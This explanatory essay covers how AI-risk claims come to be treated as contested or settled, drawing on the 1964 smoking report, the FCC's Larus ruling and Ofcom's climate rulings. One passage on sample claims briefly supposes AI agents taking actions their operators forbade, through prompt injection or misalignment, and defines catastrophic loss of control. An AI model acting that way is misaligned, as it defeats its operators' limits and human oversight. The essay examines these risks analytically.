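# How scientific and governmental consensus on contested AI risks is established and declared

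## What makes an AI risk claim contested or settled

Claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from harms people have already suffered to forecasts about systems nobody has built. Experts agree on some of these claims and dispute others. The difference matters to broadcasters, teachers, public officials and the companies that run AI assistants, because some of them must present opposing views on contested questions. They need to know when the rules allow them to state an AI risk as fact, without an opposing view.

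The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains that schools in England must by law take reasonable steps to give pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues. The duty does not cover topics on which "there is a factual consensus which pupils should be aware of". A teacher planning a lesson on AI therefore has to decide, for almost every statement, whether the duty requires her to present another view.

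A *balance duty* obliges someone to present opposing views on a contested question. Parliament imposed one on English schools, through the Education Act 1996 for most state schools. Companies write weaker versions for their AI models. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its model Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", while staying factually accurate. Businesses that build on Claude may switch off this default of balance, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* states a related aim, that people can explore controversial ideas "without being steered toward a particular worldview". The schools' rule and Anthropic's work only if someone can tell whether a consensus exists.

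A *contested claim* is one on which informed experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The existence of dissenters is not enough, or the Holocaust would count as contested because some people deny it. Disagreement between experts and the public is not enough either. According to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson classifies disputes between experts and a large part of the public separately from disputes among experts alone. A broadcaster may want to report that many viewers reject what experts conclude, but that is a report about opinion and gives no reason to give the two positions equal weight.

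Experts assessing an AI risk may not have seen the same evidence. Companies test their own models before release, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an internationally backed review of the research, notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. If two experts disagree only because one of them has seen a company's test results, their disagreement does not yet show that the claim is contested.

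A *settled claim* has enough support that presenting its denial as a live expert view would mislead. It does not have to be certain. The National Academy of Sciences, in a study requested by the US Congress, conceded that research will "never completely eliminate uncertainties" about climate change. *Advancing the Science of Climate Change*, a 2010 report quoted by the US political blog Daily Kos, sets a stricter standard. It counts conclusions as settled facts when they have passed so many independent tests that the likelihood of their turning out wrong is "vanishingly small". Its example is that the Earth is warming and that much of the warming is "very likely" due to human activities, which is itself a statement of probability. Experts can therefore settle a statement about odds without being certain of the outcome, so a claim about a future risk can also be settled.

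*Consensus* means broad agreement, not necessarily unanimous, among the relevant experts. It differs from "settled", which describes how well supported a claim is. Experts may, for example, agree early on thin evidence. A *declaration* is a public statement by a body with standing, such as a government or a national academy, that a claim is settled or a risk is real. It has a date and an author, and it may come years after the evidence or before it.

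Presenting a settled claim and its denial as if the evidence supported both equally is called *false balance*. It misleads an audience, as does presenting a contested claim as settled, which hides a real disagreement.

Philosophers of education disagree over how far a claim's status should govern how it is presented. In 2008, Michael Hand defended the *epistemic criterion*, under which a question is not controversial if the case for one side is contrary to reason. Teachers may endorse the correct answer to such a question, but they stay neutral when the controversy is legitimate. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys later objections and rejects the one he discusses at length. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, reply that learning to be rational has several dimensions, so a claim's status does not dictate how firmly a teacher should promote it. They propose an additional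 category, "soft-directive" teaching. Because their objection concerns classroom method, it has less force for a broadcaster or an official, whose main job is to inform people. Even a teacher who accepts it still has to know whether the claim is settled.

### Fact, seriousness and policy

"This model gives a novice better laboratory guidance than a search engine does" is a finding of fact. "That is a serious danger" is a judgement about how much the fact matters. "The government should license such models" is a choice of policy. People often make all three claims without separating them, and an audience that accepts the finding may think it has accepted the other two as well.

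Evidence can in principle establish the finding, because someone can run the comparison. Evidence alone cannot establish how serious the risk is. Suppose two experts both put the chance of some disaster at 1% over the next ten years, and both expect it to kill a million people if it happens. One multiplies the two figures, gets 10,000 expected deaths, and ranks the danger below several everyday hazards. The other thinks a society should give extra weight to losses from which it could not easily recover. Another study of the disaster would probably not resolve their disagreement, because they agree on the numbers and differ over values.

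Shared values can also produce agreement. The Department for Education does not treat every ethical view as a political issue, and counts protection from violence and opposition to racism among British society's shared principles. On AI, Bengio and colleagues cite polling in which people overwhelmingly regard making sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos of real people) as deeply harmful. A presenter could reasonably call this a serious wrong without finding somebody to defend it. The justification would be moral agreement, which a study counting the images could not establish.

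A policy choice also raises questions such as what a measure costs, whether it works and who bears the burden. The schools guidance distinguishes climate science from climate policy. Teachers may teach the science as fact and need not present unsubstantiated denials that humans are changing the climate, but they should treat rival solutions in a balanced way.

Drawing that line takes some care because a term like "climate change" can mean either the warming or the human role in it. The Department for Education's *Political impartiality guidance for schools* (2022), a plain-language post from the same month, moves between the two meanings. It calls climate change "scientific fact" and then lists its "causes" beside its "solutions" among the matters on which politics influences people's views. A few lines later, it says that schools need not present claims that human-caused climate change is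 not occurring. A teacher who stopped at the earlier passage could conclude that the human cause was still contested.

Bengio and colleagues say that including an AI risk in their review does not necessarily imply that it is "likely, severe, or requires policy action", and they make no specific policy recommendations.

A decision to act on a claim does not show that the claim is settled. In their review, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, and a newspaper would have been wrong to report them as evidence that the models do help. The review calls the general predicament the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for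 conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government can sensibly regulate based on a contested claim, but its officials should still tell the public that experts contest it.

### The separate claims inside "AI is dangerous"

Evidence cannot settle the statement "AI is dangerous" as it stands, because the statement combines at least five claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

| Part of the claim | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
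|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the harm or behaviour occur at all? | Verified cases |
| Mechanism | By what steps does it come about? | Experiments; reconstructions of incidents |
| Likelihood | How often does it occur, or how probable is it? | Counts of cases against opportunities; forecasts |
| Size | How much harm results, and to how many people? | Surveys of victims; estimates of damage |
| Timing | When does it occur, or by when will it? | Dated measurements; trends; forecasts |

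Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A few verified cases can establish that something happens without establishing how often. An experiment can establish a mechanism that nobody has yet used outside a laboratory.

Climate science also contains both settled and contested claims. The UK's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences state that humans are changing the Earth's climate and that "the evidence is clear". In the same passage, they list subjects of active debate, including how much warming to expect and how climate change is connected to extreme weather events.

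Ignoring these divisions leads to two mistakes. A sceptic may cite uncertainty about the size of a harm as a reason to doubt that it exists, and a campaigner may cite evidence of a well-documented harm to support claims about a much larger one. Both mistakes are easy to make about AI because the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some risks, while for others researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

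### Four sample claims

Four claims cover most of this range, from a present abuse to a forecast:

1. People use AI to make sexual images of other people without their consent.
2. AI agents sometimes take actions their operators have forbidden.
3. Current models materially help novices make biological weapons.
4. Future AI systems have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophic loss of control.

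The claim about sexual images is about whether this abuse exists. "AI" here means tools that generate pictures or video from a written request or a photograph, including "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. The consent at issue is that of the person shown, so the claim does not cover pictures of invented people. The claim does not include a number of victims or a trend. "AI has made this abuse common" would be a claim about likelihood, which a few verified cases could not support.

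The claim about forbidden actions is also about whether something happens at all, but its terms need more definition. *AI agents* are systems that not only produce text but can also act in the world with limited human oversight, for example by running code. In Anthropic's usage, an *operator* is a business that deploys a model and gives it instructions. The claim uses the word slightly more broadly, for anyone who puts an agent to work and sets its limits. "Forbidden" means that the operator ruled out the action beforehand, not that they merely regretted it afterwards. "Sometimes" does not imply any particular rate.

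The wording also leaves the mechanism unspecified. An agent might cross a limit by mistake, because an attacker hid instructions in a web page that the agent reads (*prompt injection*), or because it is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. These explanations have very different implications for future danger, and evidence that agents cross limits does not show which one is correct. Speakers should also say whether the agent acted in a test or in ordinary use.

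The claim about biological weapons is causal. *Uplift* is the extra ability that access to an AI system gives someone, compared with the tools they already had, such as an internet search. A model that repeats what a novice could readily find elsewhere gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. "Materially" means the difference is large enough to matter to the outcome. "Novices" are people with little prior knowledge of the field, so a finding that models speed up the work of trained biologists would support a different claim. "Make" is the hardest part of the claim to establish, because a person with good instructions still needs materials and has to carry out the work.

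A claim about "current" models could be false one year and true the next, because the models change. For example, the review by Bengio and colleagues covers evidence published before December 2025, so it is not enough by itself to establish whether such a claim holds for models released later.

The remaining claim concerns *loss of control*, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An operator who shuts down an agent after it breaks a rule has not lost control in this sense. The scenarios vary in severity, and "catastrophic" limits the claim to the grave ones, which at the extreme include human extinction. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them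 the opportunity. They also say that experts who disagree about the overall risk disagree about how AI will develop in these respects.

"Substantial chance" is the vaguest phrase in the four claims. Two people who both put the chance at 2% may disagree about whether the stakes make that substantial, which is a disagreement about seriousness even though the sentence reads like a forecast. "Future" sets no date. For experts to accept or reject the claim on the evidence, it would have to specify a probability, a level of harm and a deadline, such as at least a 5% chance that before 2100 AI systems escape human control and kill more than a billion people.

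## How a government finding on smoking ended a duty to air the other side

The Fairness Doctrine once required American radio and television stations to air opposing views on controversial public issues. In *Larus & Brother Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that stations could warn their audiences about cigarettes without also broadcasting the view that smoking might be safe, because they could reasonably treat the harm as beyond controversy. Documents survive from every stage of the case, from the scientists' review of the evidence to the judges' opinion.

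The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, set out the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report on editorializing, although its roots go back to the first years of broadcast regulation. Congress gave it a basis in statute in 1959, and the FCC abandoned it in 1987. The U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the doctrine in 1969, described it as requiring stations to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage. It applied to "controversial issues of public importance" and did not require equal time. The station first judged whether an issue was controversial and who should speak for the other side, and the FCC could review that judgement after a complaint or when the station's licence came up for renewal.

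### Choosing the committee

Scientists had declared smoking dangerous well before the US government settled on a position. The Public Health Service's 1964 *Report of the Advisory Committee to the Surgeon General* recounts the earlier findings. In 1956, two federal research institutes and two health charities set up a study group that reviewed 16 studies from five countries and concluded that excessive cigarette smoking causes lung cancer. Leroy Burney, who headed the Public Health Service as Surgeon General, said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly supported this conclusion, and in 1959 he called smoking the main factor in the rise of lung cancer. Medical bodies in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Scandinavia also issued warnings during the 1950s.

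The argument continued after these statements. In June 1961 the presidents of four American health associations asked President Kennedy to set up a national commission, and a year later Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced that an expert committee would review all the data afresh.

In late July 1962, Terry met with interested organizations, including medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the cigarette manufacturers. Together they drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors. Any organization could strike a name without giving a reason, so the tobacco industry had the same veto as the American Cancer Society. The organizers also took care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health. Terry chose ten men from the remaining names.

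None of the ten was an expert on smoking. Kenneth Warner, a public health scholar, calls this "essential" in his foreword to LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber's *Clearing the Air* (2024), a history of the report by people who worked on it. The rule shut out many of the people who knew the evidence best, which the committee partly made up for by drawing on 155 consultants. But it would also make it hard for the industry to claim that opponents of smoking had packed the panel. Cigarette companies had even helped with the work, and the committee thanked six manufacturers and the Tobacco Institute in its acknowledgements for their cooperation.

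The July meeting also separated the scientific finding from any decision about what to do. The Public Health Service account describes two phases. In the first, the committee would assess the nature and size of the health hazard without doing new research or recommending action. Officials would plan the second phase only after receiving the committee's report, because recommendations would require different skills and reach beyond health. The committee's ten scientists could therefore agree that smoking caused disease without having to agree on how the government should treat a large and legal industry.

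The committee members had been promised full control of the study. In May 1963 they learned that their timetable had been abruptly cut, according to an endorsement by Ruth Malone, a former editor of the journal *Tobacco Control*, in the book by LeMaistre and colleagues. The members threatened to resign together at a press conference, and kept control.

### Inferring a cause

The committee reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. None of them described an experiment that assigned people to smoke for decades and counted the deaths, which would have been the most direct test but which nobody could run. The main evidence came from observing people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke.

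Most of the evidence came from two kinds of study. In a *retrospective* study, researchers start with people's histories, for example by comparing the past smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. Researchers had published 29 such studies of lung cancer since 1939. In a *prospective* study, researchers recruit people and follow them for years to see who falls ill or dies. Critics attacked the retrospective studies in the 1950s and later raised the same kinds of objection to the prospective ones.

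Either kind of study can show that smoking and a disease go together. Showing that one causes the other takes a further step. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health, in *Criteria for Judgment*, the chapter on its methods, stated that statistics cannot prove causation and that the causal meaning of an association "is a matter of judgment". It named five criteria to guide that judgement:

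- **Consistency:** whether different studies, using different methods and groups of people, find the same association.
- **Strength:** how much more common the disease is among people with the exposure.
- **Specificity:** how closely the exposure goes with one particular disease.
- **Timing:** whether the exposure comes before the disease.
- **Coherence:** whether a causal explanation fits the other known facts, such as the biology of the disease and its changing frequency in the population.

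The committee treated none of the five criteria as sufficient by itself. Smoking does poorly on specificity because smokers have higher death rates from several diseases, but a critic who pointed to that weakness still had to address the other evidence.

The report's headline figure was a 70% higher death rate among smokers than among non-smokers. Senator Frank Moss later gave figures by disease, with smokers' death rate 70% higher for coronary heart disease, 500% higher for bronchitis and emphysema, and 1,000% higher for lung cancer. An FCC commissioner quoted these figures in a separate opinion attached to FCC (1970), the order that the Fourth Circuit later reviewed.

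A rate 1,000% higher is eleven times the non-smokers' rate, so to explain it away a critic would need some other difference between smokers and non-smokers that itself had an enormous effect on lung cancer. Diet, occupation or some other habit could more easily explain a 70% difference. The official conclusions also came at different speeds. In 1964 the committee named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men. According to extracts quoted by the Fourth Circuit, the Public Health Service was calling the link with lung cancer in women causal by 1968. The extracts also show that in 1967 it wrote of evidence suggesting how smoking "may" cause heart deaths, and a year later concluded that smoking can contribute to them.

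Members of the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health argued at several meetings over the word "cause". The committee reported that no member used it in an absolute sense, and that all accepted that diseases arise from several factors acting together. They deliberately chose phrases such as "a cause" and "a major cause" to express their conviction. In this sense of the word, a lifelong smoker who never develops cancer does not refute the finding. Later reviewers kept the framework. The methods chapter of the Surgeon General's 2004 report, *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, covers all five criteria and adds others, including experiment and whether risk rises with dose.

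Terry released the report on Saturday, January 11, 1964. According to the National Library of Medicine, he chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. Warner writes that cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the next three months but by only 5% for the whole year.

### The 1967 ruling on cigarette advertising

In 1965 Congress required every cigarette packet to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but it barred federal agencies from requiring a similar warning in advertisements.

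The FCC's *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967) records that Senate and House committees had read the evidence differently. The Senate Commerce Committee took testimony from 39 doctors and scientists who thought it unproven that smoking causes lung cancer or other diseases. It sided with the Surgeon General's committee anyway, because no prominent medical or scientific body that had systematically reviewed the evidence disagreed. The House committee declined to conclude either way. The Senate committee's approach gave more weight to organized reviews than to the number of dissenters.

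In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a New York lawyer, asked WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He argued that commercials showing smokers as manly and sophisticated presented one side of a controversial issue. The station replied that it had already covered the health question in its news and information programmes and had carried five announcements from the American Cancer Society.

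The FCC ruled for Banzhaf in June 1967 and confirmed the ruling that September. It required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to devote "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. The FCC refused his request for roughly equal time. It thought equal time would probably eliminate or sharply reduce cigarette advertising on the air, a result Congress had avoided. It also limited the ruling to cigarettes.

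At this stage, the scientific finding had triggered the duty to air both sides. The FCC treated the health hazard as the neglected side of a controversy, which meant the other side also had a claim to airtime. In November 1967 it told one licensee that a station that refused cigarette advertisements but broadcast warnings about smoking would also have to carry pro-smoking messages. If a station did run the advertisements, the FCC held that the manufacturers had already presented their side and were owed no further time to answer the warnings.

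Broadcasters and cigarette companies challenged the ruling in court and lost. In the D.C. Circuit's *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the judges rested their decision mainly on stations' duty to serve the public interest, which they said "indisputably includes the public health". They acknowledged that the danger was "not established beyond all doubt" but said a "compelling cumulation of statistical evidence" supported it. They also quoted the one commissioner who had doubted the ruling's validity but thought the evidence of danger approached proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

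The FCC claimed no medical expertise. The D.C. Circuit approved of its reliance on the Surgeon General's committee, whose findings had been adopted in substance by the health department, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices misleading advertising) and the Senate Commerce Committee. Congress had also acted on them. The judges saw no reason to give the manufacturers rebuttal time, since a public health rationale could hardly justify making stations say that smoking might be harmless. That reasoning already weighed against requiring balance, although the FCC still described the issue as controversial.

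### The end of the duty to air a reply

Early in 1969 the FCC proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress acted first, passing the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which outlawed cigarette advertising on the air after January 1, 1971. The Act also changed the label to "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health".

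The manufacturers did not fight the ban. Joseph Cullman, who ran Philip Morris and chaired the Tobacco Institute's executive committee, told senators that the companies would stop advertising on the air if broadcasters released them all from their contracts at the same time. Some broadcasters sued, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). The court reasoned that the broadcasters had lost revenue but no right to speak, since nothing in the Act stopped a station from airing its own view of smoking.

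Under the Fairness Doctrine, warnings about smoking counted as the reply to cigarette commercials while those commercials ran. Once the ban took the commercials off the air, a station that told people to give up cigarettes would be presenting only one side. The Tobacco Institute argued that such a station would have to make time for the view that smoking may not be hazardous.

Broadcasters who wrote to the FCC disagreed about this. Some thought past rulings required a reply, while several others judged that the general question of whether smoking harms health was no longer controversial. Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking group, insisted that smoking was still a controversial issue of the greatest importance and wanted the FCC to make stations keep broadcasting warnings after the commercials ended.

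In December 1970 the FCC ruled that stations did not have to air a reply. It cited the government's 1967, 1968 and 1969 reports on the health consequences of smoking, which it called "overwhelming evidence" of a general hazard. It also cited the stronger label and the advertising ban. The FCC found the industry's consent to the ban hard to reconcile with the claim that a station could not reasonably regard the matter as closed. In an admittedly far-fetched comparison, it said that a station that warned parents to keep aspirin away from children would not have to find someone to say that aspirin was safe for them.

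Several broadcasters had concluded that the matter was settled, and the FCC wrote in its ruling that it would "decline to upset that judgment as unreasonable". The FCC did not itself declare the matter settled. It had previously required stations to air a reply, but now it left the choice to each station, so one that still thought the issue controversial could put a tobacco spokesman on the air.

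The Tobacco Institute and several manufacturers asked the Fourth Circuit to overturn the order. They complained that the FCC had reversed itself without a reasoned basis and had given no objective standard for deciding when a controversy ends. They also cited the FCC chairman's testimony at a 1969 Senate hearing that warnings would call for an opposing speaker "as long as this remains in controversy". They argued that the order violated free speech by pressing stations to broadcast an official government view.

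The Fourth Circuit rejected all of these arguments in August 1971. It found that the three annual health reports and the 1969 Act, which strengthened the warning label and banned broadcast cigarette advertising, adequately explained the FCC's change of course. The court said that the chairman had spoken unofficially and that, in any case, the fairness doctrine "requires a current judgment", so a station or the FCC could find that an issue was no longer controversial. On free speech, it noted that the order neither required anyone to broadcast warnings nor forbade pro-smoking messages. It concluded that a licensee could now reasonably assume that "the detrimental effects of cigarette smoking on health are beyond controversy".

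The judges answered the complaint about an objective standard less fully. They held that the data were adequate in this case but did not say how much evidence another claim would need. *Larus* is therefore a precedent for letting a duty of balance lapse, but it does not establish when that should happen.

The court said the ban entitled the FCC to infer that Congress had found the evidence "essentially valid". The ban alone would be weak support for that inference, because a ban can be a mere precaution. The inference is stronger because Congress also replaced "may be hazardous" on the label with a statement that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking was dangerous. The annual reports also gave the FCC a scientific basis that did not depend on what Congress thought.

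### From evidence to ruling

| Step | Date | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly 1950–1963 | Studies comparing disease and death among smokers and non-smokers |
| Expert finding | January 1964 | A causal conclusion from a panel whose members the industry could veto |
| Official adoption | 1965–1970 | Two Acts of Congress, and government reports that updated the finding |
| Regulator's ruling | December 1970 | Permission for stations to treat the general hazard as uncontroversial |
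| Court review | August 1971 | Confirmation that the FCC had a rational basis for its change of view |

Almost seven years passed between the committee's report and the FCC's order. New research alone does not account for the gap. In July 1967 the Surgeon General told Congress that more than 2,000 further studies had strengthened the 1964 conclusions and that none called them into question. Two months later the FCC still described smoking as a controversial issue.

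Official adoption seems to explain much of the change, since the stronger label and the ban both came after 1967. But the FCC's use of "controversial" is a poor gauge of what scientists thought. In 1967 the doctrine applied to the commercials only if they raised a controversial issue, so calling smoking controversial helped the FCC get health warnings on the air. By the end of 1970, calling it controversial would have put the industry's denials on the air.

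### What stayed open, and how doubt slowed the result

The FCC limited its order to the proposition that cigarette smoking is a hazard to public health because it is the main cause of lung cancer and the most important cause of chronic bronchitis and emphysema. It refused to issue a blanket ruling on anti-smoking messages. Stations might still have to air opposing views if they broadcast disputed claims about particular studies or statistics, or about what the government should do.

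The number of deaths was one such statistic. The commissioner who partly dissented from the order attributed about 53,000 lung cancer deaths in 1969 to smoking, then cited a figure of 300,000 a year for all smoking-related deaths, "if one accepts" it. A station could say as fact that smoking was hazardous, but it might still have to air a response if it broadcast the larger figure or a call to ban cigarettes.

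The FCC did not readily apply the cigarette ruling to other products. It refused to treat commercials for large cars and leaded petrol as one side of a controversial issue. The campaign group Friends of the Earth challenged that refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Fairness Doctrine* (1971).

The order let stations air warnings about smoking without airing a reply, but it did not require them to air any warnings. The FCC turned down the rule that Action on Smoking and Health had asked for, and said only that it would consider a station's treatment of smoking as part of its overall record at licence renewal. The partly dissenting commissioner expected the number of warnings to fall substantially. The president of the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers thought so too, and told financial analysts that fewer anti-smoking messages would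 help the industry recover from the loss of its commercials.

The industry had been contesting the science since at least 1954, when manufacturers, growers and warehousemen founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to the Public Health Service account, the committee gave research grants and issued reports, and the nine scientists on its advisory board kept their posts at other institutions. Paying for research is not in itself deceptive, but a 1969 internal document from the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson called doubt "our product" and described it as a means of establishing a controversy. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public about the health effects of smoking for decades.

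A balance duty makes this strategy more rewarding, because when stations must give time to both sides of any controversy, a company that prolongs the controversy also prolongs its claim to airtime. The Tobacco Institute was still pressing that claim in 1970, more than a decade after Burney had named smoking as the principal factor in the rise of lung cancer. By 1969, 71% of adults believed that smoking causes lung cancer, up from 44% in 1958, according to Gallup figures quoted by the partly dissenting commissioner.

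It is hard to say how much of the delay the industry's campaign caused, because legislators had other reasons to hesitate. The House committee that declined to judge the medical evidence in 1965 also warned in its report that acting on the evidence could have economic consequences for tobacco growers, manufacturers and retailers, and for the television, radio and publishing businesses that sold cigarette advertising.

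## Where opposing views are required today, and what exempts a question

The American Fairness Doctrine ended in 1987, but British broadcasters, English schools and Ohio's public universities still have similar legal duties. The US government attaches neutrality conditions to the AI models it buys, and AI companies and Wikipedia's editors have written their own rules. Some of these rules exempt a question when experts agree on the answer, while others apply as long as politicians argue about it, whatever the experts think.

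### Ofcom's two duties

Ofcom, which regulates British television and radio, requires news on any subject to be "reported with due accuracy and presented with due impartiality" (Rule 5.1 of the Broadcasting Code, in *Section five*). Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so a station need not divide its time equally between views or find an alternative viewpoint for every news story.

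A separate duty extends beyond news to discussion programmes, documentaries and drama. It applies to "matters of political or industrial controversy and matters relating to current public policy". Ofcom defines a controversy as a political or industrial issue on which politicians, industry or the media are in debate. A policy matter qualifies if a government or public body is discussing the policy or has already decided on it, whether or not it is in debate. A programme about AI licensing could therefore come under the rule even if every party in Parliament supported licensing.

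On such matters the broadcaster must preserve due impartiality, either within one programme or across a linked series. Presenters outside the news may give their own opinions if the programme or series adequately represents alternative viewpoints. Mentioning the other side only to dismiss it does not meet this requirement. These rules bind television channels and national radio stations. Local radio has a looser rule against giving one opinion undue prominence, and newspapers have no impartiality duty.

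The exemption is in paragraph 1.36 of the guidance. To judge whether an issue is controversial or "broadly settled", broadcasters should consider factors such as independent reports commissioned by, for example, Parliament. They should also consider whether science has already established the point, and whether bodies such as the main political parties or leading scientific institutions seem to dispute it. Ofcom's example of a settled issue is "the scientific principles behind the theory of Anthropogenic Global Warming" (warming caused by humans). *Broadcast coverage of climate energy and net zero*, Ofcom's 2024 reply to an information request, repeats the example.

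This test depends on politics as well as science. If a large political party began to deny a well-established finding, a broadcaster would have a weaker case for calling the issue settled, even if no scientist had changed their mind. It is unclear how much weaker, because the factors are examples and have no stated weights. Ofcom also warns that an issue can remain controversial even when most of a station's audience shares one view of it.

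Even when the duty applies, it "will not always be necessary" under paragraph 1.42 for a broadcaster to include an opposing view that is inconsistent with established fact or at odds with the established view of the majority. A programme on climate policy can therefore debate carbon taxes without including someone who denies that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

The broadcaster makes the first judgement, and Ofcom can overrule it after a complaint. The High Court recently took a strict view of the broadcaster's duty. GB News broadcast an hour with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in February 2024 and planned a later programme with the Labour leader, which never happened. Ofcom found a breach and imposed a £100,000 penalty. Mrs Justice Collins Rice upheld both in a judgment that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *GB News -v- OFCOM* (2026) dates to 4 December 2026. According to Glass,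 in *GB News loses High Court challenge against Ofcom over Rishi Sunak show*, the judge said that a duty of outcome "is not a duty of best endeavours".

The case was about a missing guest, and nobody claimed that the issue was settled. But a station that leaves out an opposing view because it honestly believes the question is settled probably also bears the risk that Ofcom will disagree. American stations had more protection in *Larus*, where the court asked only whether they could reasonably regard the harm of smoking as beyond controversy.

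### How the exemption worked for climate change

In March 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that denied the scientific consensus. In its first major climate ruling, Ofcom regarded the human role in warming as settled science, so the duty to include opposing views did not apply to most of the film. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the duty did apply to a discussion of the policies said to follow from mainstream climate theory, and Channel 4 had failed to include a wide enough range of views in that part.

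Because the question was settled, the deniers did not have to air the consensus view, and a programme defending the consensus would not have had to air theirs. Ending the duty of balance does not require programmes to be accurate, so a separate rule has to, and Ofcom's accuracy rule is weaker for other programmes than for news. Under that weaker rule, a programme must not materially mislead the audience, and in 2008 Ofcom decided that the *Swindle* film had not done so in a way that caused harm.

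People and institutions can also complain that a programme treated them unfairly. Ofcom (2008) lists an upheld complaint by Sir David King, the government's former chief scientific adviser. It also lists partly upheld complaints by the oceanographer Carl Wunsch and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Fairness complaints protect the reputations of those a programme discusses, so they can address a false statement about the climate only if it also treats someone unfairly.

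That route produced another climate ruling in 2026, when Ofcom found that the channel Talk had been unfair to the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics complained in Byline Times (2026) that the comments were "demonstrably inaccurate" and that Ofcom should have been able to act on that ground. He objects to Ofcom classifying Talk's shows as current affairs, which need not meet the accuracy standard for news. Ofcom bases the classification largely on format, with a newsreader, a running order and short reports suggesting news and long discussions with guests suggesting current affairs. Speculation about AI catastrophe is more likely to come up in a long discussion than in a bulletin, so the weaker standard would often apply to it.

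The BBC reached its position on climate through a series of mistakes. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. He thought programmes gave marginal opinions too much attention because they applied impartiality too rigidly. The BBC says the Trust drew up guidelines that year. Yet in February 2014 Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Lord Lawson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who chaired a think tank critical of climate policy, alongside the climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins. The BBC upheld a complaint that the item had given their views of the science equal weight.

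*Today* invited Lawson back on 10 August 2017 to answer Al Gore's claims about the economics of renewable energy. This time the programme interviewed him separately from any scientist, but he still moved on to the science. He said that experts and the IPCC agreed there had been no increase in extreme weather events, and that official figures showed a slight fall in average world temperature over the past ten years. The presenter did not adequately challenge either statement.

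Ofcom (2018) examined four of his statements. It found the two scientific claims incorrect and ruled that the programme had breached the duty of due accuracy in news. It accepted the other two, on energy costs and subsidies, as duly accurate, partly because the BBC could support them with government data and the BBC's own analyst had agreed with him about subsidies in Britain. The BBC had at first called the scientific claims "at the least, contestable", but in January 2018 changed its published finding to say that they "were wrong".

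Ofcom faulted the BBC for failing to tell listeners that Lawson's view of the science ran counter to the weight of scientific opinion, and for failing to prepare the presenter to challenge a guest whose views were well known. It did not object to his appearance. The BBC corrected the claims at 06:50 the next morning, a much earlier slot than the original interview's. Ofcom thought the slot "not ideal", because many people listen at the same time each day, but it found no breach of the rule on corrections.

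In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, sent staff guidance that stated the exemption more bluntly: "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". The guidance still allowed sceptics to take part in discussions of how fast and how severely the climate would change, or what governments should do. The equivalent for AI would be to accept that a harm exists while still debating its rate, its future size and the remedy.

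Ofcom is reconsidering how its rules apply to long discussions. It had declined to pursue complaints about climate coverage in five Talk programmes from late 2025. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, then threatened legal action, according to The Ecologist's *Ofcom 'investigating climate denial'*. In a letter of 23 March 2026 (*Various programmes on Talk, 21 October*, 2026), Ofcom withdrew two of its refusals because its approach "required reconsideration", and opened investigations. It stood by the other three and published its reasons.

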